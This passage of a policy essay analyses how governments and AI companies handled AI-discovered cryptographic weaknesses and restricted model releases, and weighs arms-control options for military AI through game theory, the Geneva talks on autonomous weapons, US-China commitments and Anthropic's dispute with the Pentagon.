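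The criteria for keeping or disclosing a flaw mostly support what the companies and the government did. When the NSA found a flaw in how Windows checks security certificates, it told Microsoft, and both announced it on the day the fix came out in January 2020. But no single company can fix a mathematical weakness. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Publishing the method now would help attackers long before most users could protect themselves. Saying nothing would also be dangerous because, as the companies point out, laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. The charter allows intermediate choices, including a warning that explains the remedy but leaves out the method.

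While the algorithms are kept secret, however, a hospital or a small bank can't tell which of its systems are affected, so it can't decide which to replace first. The official warnings added to the confusion. According to The Rupture Brief, one notice on 2 December described "a significant threat", while another found no immediate and widespread one. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm the markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. Rival researchers can also learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find.

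The harder problem is the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems but also intercepts foreign communications, including encrypted messages that it can store now and read later. The weaknesses would be extremely valuable for interception, and more so the longer foreign governments take to switch algorithms. The agency has nevertheless urged a faster switch, which is good evidence that it put defence first. Outsiders can't check what it did between the companies' report and the public warning, or whether the review board considered the matter. The charter applies only to the government, so no rule required Anthropic or OpenAI to let officials influence the timing.

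Anthropic was much more open when deployed systems were not at risk. In July 2026 it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on an existing attack against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so cryptographers could study both without endangering anyone's data.

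### Advantage, spread and obligation

The restricted release of Mythos in April struck a reasonable balance between gaining an advantage from the model and limiting its spread. American companies could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool, and Anthropic kept the weights and could remove a user it had doubts about, as it did with the telecoms company. The weakness was in how partners were chosen. If the Post is right, Anthropic added partners to an agreed list and told the government afterwards, which made officials less willing to trust it in June.

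The June order was almost entirely about preventing spread. Even the letter that relaxed it based the decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks". Commerce also sacrificed much of the American advantage, because the shutdown left American companies and government agencies without Mythos for two weeks. The December disclosure was better judged. It gave defenders a clear remedy, kept the method from attackers and informed at least one ally, although the government's exclusive knowledge still can't be checked.

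The United States hardly considered its obligations to other countries in June. Neither the executive order nor the published extracts from the two letters mention allies. No treaty entitles an ally to an American company's model, but the North Atlantic Treaty commits members to "mutual aid" in building their capacity to resist attack. The United States also supports voluntary UN norms from 2015, which encourage states to report flaws responsibly and share remedies. These commitments would not have decided the case, but they were good reasons to consult allies before cutting off their access.

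It would also have been practical to exempt allied cybersecurity agencies. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of Fable's many users, but the organisations using Mythos were on a list. Two weeks after the shutdown, Commerce exempted American institutions by naming them in an annex to a letter. It could have named the allied agencies in the same way on the first day.

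## Deciding whether to accept limits on military AI

A government gives up more by accepting a limit on a military AI capability than by refusing to share it, because the limit also restricts its own forces. Accepting the limit can still be worthwhile if a rival does the same and each side has good reason to believe that the other is complying.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state in a year, with State A's result first.

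| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do better if neither builds than if both do, since they save money and run less risk of an accidental war. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by building and only 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and each gets 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reuters reported that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, used that term for the problem at a summit on military AI in February 2026.

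Restraint becomes stable if a state gains less by building alone than it would if both sides held back. The gain from building alone might be smaller because the weapon is unreliable, allies object to it, or the rival would soon copy it. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. In AI, a state that builds first also gains less if its rival can match the system within a few months.

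Even if the reward for building alone is smaller, A still needs to trust B, because A does better by building if B builds. Suppose building alone brings only 2. If A thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B will restrain itself, restraint is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as building. If A thinks the chance is lower, it should build.

The other way to make restraint stable is to catch and punish cheating. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty, a state that builds alone gets 4 − *pF* on average. It gains nothing by cheating if this is no more than the 3 it gets by complying, so *pF* must be at least 1. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of 2 is enough. With a 10% chance, the penalty has to be 10, which is two and a half times the 4 a state gets by cheating undetected.

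An agreement that only just reaches this threshold is fragile. Suppose the penalty applies to any state that builds, even if both do, and A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*. Restraining is then worth 3*q* to A and building is worth 2 + 2*q* − *pF*, so A should restrain only if *q* is at least 2 − *pF*. If *pF* is exactly 1, A has to be certain that B will restrain. If *pF* is 1.5, a 50% chance is enough, and if it is 2, A should restrain even if it expects B to build.

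No world police force exists to punish a state that breaks an agreement limiting military AI, so the main penalty is usually that the other side starts building the banned systems too. Suppose a state hides its cheating for two years in an agreement that would otherwise have lasted ten. If it gains one unit of benefit in each of those two years and loses one in each of the remaining eight, it ends up six units worse off, unless two years is long enough to win a war.

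### Checking a limit on software

Violations of limits on AI are hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts from both sides could check that measurement against the same physical standard.

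Nobody can yet do anything similar with a trained model. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to work out what it has learned, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector who understood a model would also have to know that the army had not replaced it after the inspection.

Ukraine's AI-guided drones, whose pilots still pick the target, show how small the difference can be between a human-controlled weapon and an autonomous one. Software that can follow a tank in a camera image is close to software that can search for one, and both kinds of drone may use the same aircraft, camera and processor. A state could therefore display a fleet of drones that complied with a ban on autonomous weapons, then make them autonomous with a software update.

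Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), suggest four ways round this: intrusive inspections, limits on a system's physical features, limits on behaviour that others can observe, and controls on computing hardware. Belfield's proposed register of chips, an example of the last, would help with frontier models but do little about drones, whose software needs few chips. Physical and behavioural limits look more useful for weapons. For example, a treaty could restrict how long an armed drone may fly without a link to its operator, or forbid such drones near a border. Satellites and radar could detect some breaches of a border rule, but a rule about links would be harder to check because an army can also control drones through a cable.

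In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check attacks after they happen. For each attack, the weapon's owner would store a record of what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. The owner would then compute a hash of the record, a short code that would come out different if anyone altered the record, and give it to a treaty organisation while keeping the record itself secret. If another state later complained about the attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code.

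This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards. But it would not prove that the operator had time to think, and a state could fail to register some attacks. It would also do nothing about an autonomous mode that an army kept in reserve for a major war. The method therefore suits rules about how states use weapons better than rules about which weapons they may own.

Inspections can also expose secrets. If each government lost secrets worth 1, restraint would be worth only 2, the same as an arms race, and neither would have a reason to sign. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed cuts. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on a 1972 accord in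 which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships that met at sea. The accord didn't require either navy to give up ships, so neither had much to gain by cheating.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed binding limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It works through protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties adopted the latest of the five in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

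The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries stopped progress towards binding rules (The Japan Times, 2021). In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a ban by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the world was close to letting machines target people by themselves (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

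An expert group spent three years preparing for the November 2026 conference. According to a UN transcript, it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report included a set of elements for a possible agreement. But opposition from Russia and the United States had raised doubts about the outcome (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

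Support for a treaty looked broad or overwhelming, depending on the question. The last three counts below come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

| When | States in favour | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| UN committee vote, 29 October | 163, with 5 against and 9 abstaining | Negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons |
| Start of the conference | 130 | A legally binding instrument |
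| Middle of the conference | 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it |
| August | Over 70, including 66 parties to the convention | Starting negotiations from the expert group's text |

An "instrument" need not be binding, which probably helped the UN resolution win so many votes. The August figure, from Stop Killer Robots (2026), is the strictest test because it counts governments that said they were ready to begin. The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties, they made up 77% of the membership. That would have met the Arms Trade Treaty's three-quarters rule for amendments, which would have required 96 votes, but under consensus one member could have blocked a decision even if the other 127 supported it.

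#### What the main states wanted

The United States set out its objections to a treaty in a working paper on 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States proposed that the expert group spend five more years on a non-binding text. It argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that governments can update voluntary rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also said that nobody had shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

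The point about speed is fair, since a treaty can take years to enter into force. The point about separate rules is weaker, because the law of war already differs between states. The United States, for example, has never joined Additional Protocol I. The claim about civilians may hold for some weapons, such as a missile that turns away when it fails to recognise its target. But it is an argument against banning all autonomous weapons, and most of the treaty's supporters were not asking for a total ban. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans can't adequately predict or control.

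Russia also maintains that existing law is sufficient. In an earlier paper cited by Jurist, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia, Israel, the United States, Belarus and North Korea voted against the UN resolution in October.

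China was not among those five opponents, but the ban it supported was narrow. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that had several features at once, including being impossible to stop once started and learning by themselves in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the definition would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off. A treaty using this definition would therefore limit almost nothing that China is likely to field.

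Most European governments disagreed with Washington. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Norway asked for a strong mandate covering both prohibitions and regulations. Since 2022, France and Germany have backed a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. That would leave them free to build many autonomous systems, so they disagree with the United States less about which weapons to allow than about whether a treaty is needed.

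#### How the mandate shrank

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a negotiating mandate in October. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries, but his account of the wording is the most detailed available.

| Time | Proposed task for the expert group |
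|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years |
| Afternoon of Friday 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
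| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties adopted the last version. The group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the group to work out which weapons the law already forbids and which it should regulate.

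The Swiss foreign ministry called the new mandate a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC 2026). The group's previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN 2025), so it has progressed from listing what an agreement might contain to drafting one. But Russia and the United States can still block any sentence of the draft, and can block the draft again when the parties choose its legal form.

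Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the Geneva talks. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, after failing to get what they wanted in Geneva. Such a treaty would not bind the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons, so it would do little to change the competition among them. It could still affect them indirectly, by making the weapons harder to sell and to use in operations with allies. The United States never joined the mine ban but hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades afterwards. Because it was outside the treaty, it could easily reverse course, as it did with its new mine policy of December 2025.

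### Promises without legal force

A political commitment requires less of a government than a treaty does, so it should be easier to reach. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, give senior officials oversight of the most consequential uses, train the people who operate it, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version omitted this.

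By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It bans no weapons and provides for no inspections, so it is useful mainly for getting armed forces to adopt practices that also protect their own soldiers. A state loses little by following such practices even if its rival ignores them.

American policy at the summits on responsible military AI suggests that the declaration now carries less weight in Washington. The United States and China both backed the first summit's call to action, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States supported the final document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text of 20 principles, and that the United States and China declined. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. The principles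 included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. They closely resemble what the United States had asked other countries to endorse three years earlier, so their content alone does not easily explain its refusal.

Promises between the United States and China have the advantage of involving the two main rivals. In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country can check the other's command system, but the promise is still fairly credible because a state that let software launch its missiles would mostly endanger itself. In the game, building alone therefore brings less than 3. However, the statement does not cover warning systems, and faulty software there could mislead the person deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

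The 2026 understanding on military AI is much vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

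A spoken promise like this is hard to enforce. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that somebody approved the whole operation a week earlier. The September summit may produce a more practical result. Afterward, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If an autonomous vessel rammed a Chinese ship by mistake, a working channel could help the two governments treat the collision as an accident, even if they had never agreed on what counts as human control.

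### Limits a government sets for itself

American forces already have a rule on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither requires a person to approve each target nor bans any class of weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, because they have to react faster than a person can. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

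The directive is useful because it makes named officials answerable for a weapon before it is deployed. But it does little to reassure a rival, since "appropriate" can mean almost anything and the Pentagon can rewrite the text on its own. Article 36 reviews of new weapons also do little to reassure rivals when states keep them secret.

A supplier can also try to limit what a government does. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use, so the dispute was largely about who had the right to decide how the military could use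 the model.

After Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a label that shuts its products out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

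The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army that relies on a supplier's model has reason to worry about losing access, as allies did in June when Washington cut them off from Anthropic's model. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from another supplier. Excluding the company as a security risk goes further and may discourage other suppliers from asking for any conditions.

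A supplier's terms limit military AI only to the extent that the government cannot easily turn to other suppliers. The Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies by May 2026, so Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some uses but did not prevent those uses. Congress would have to write the two limits into law to make them apply to every supplier.

### The charge that rivals would cheat

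Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that any agreement on AI would bind only one side. American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, they write, while China's Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it there. China favours such agreements, on their account, partly because it is behind and would gain if the leader slowed down. They think verification is almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of their paper that makes this last point.)

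They have some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in the world, with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned its scale only from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. A democracy would have found it much harder to hide a programme that large for that long.

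In the model, while B builds in secret, A gets 0 a year instead of the 2 it would get by building too. Suppose it takes A three years to discover the cheating, six months to withdraw from the treaty and a year to build the weapon. A loses 2 a year for four and a half years, or 9 in total. Mutual restraint is worth only 1 a year more to A than an arms race, so it would take nine years of restraint to make up for one such deception.

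A can reduce its loss from 9 to 3.5 if better checks cut detection time to one year and continued research lets it build in three months. However, B may see keeping a design ready as preparation for cheating.

Supporters of arms control can point to agreements that had better checks than the germ-weapons ban. Under the INF treaty, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors present. The ban largely worked for two decades before Russia developed a missile that it forbade. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Fujimoto and Benz credit such treaties with removing weapons that made both sides less secure.

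A government that secretly breaks a limit on military AI also gains less from being the only one to build a weapon, because it has to hide it. If its army needs years of exercises to use AI well, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven, those exercises are hard to keep secret. The government also can't export the weapon or rely on it in small wars without revealing it. Secrecy is less of a drawback for software that an army can test in simulation and install at the last moment.

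Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weaker when they extend their conclusion to every limit on AI. The claim that no inspector can tell a military model from a civilian one is a good objection to a cap on general-purpose models. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that a person must choose each human target, because investigators can sometimes reconstruct an attack from wreckage, intercepted signals and stored records. Their alternative, denying China chips and other inputs, would also do little about autonomous drones. The idea that talks on military AI are a Chinese trap fits poorly with what happened in Geneva, where Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the United States opposed a mandate for a binding treaty.

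Whether a government should accept a limit depends mainly on how much it would lose if a rival broke the same limit. It would lose almost nothing by keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, testing its weapons properly or reporting accidents, so it can do those things without inspecting the rival. It would give up more by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, because infantry is a common target, but breaches in a long war would probably come to light. A promise never to develop software that lets drones choose their own targets is the hardest to justify at present, because the software could matter a great deal in a war between large armies and a rival could keep it hidden on a disk until it was needed.
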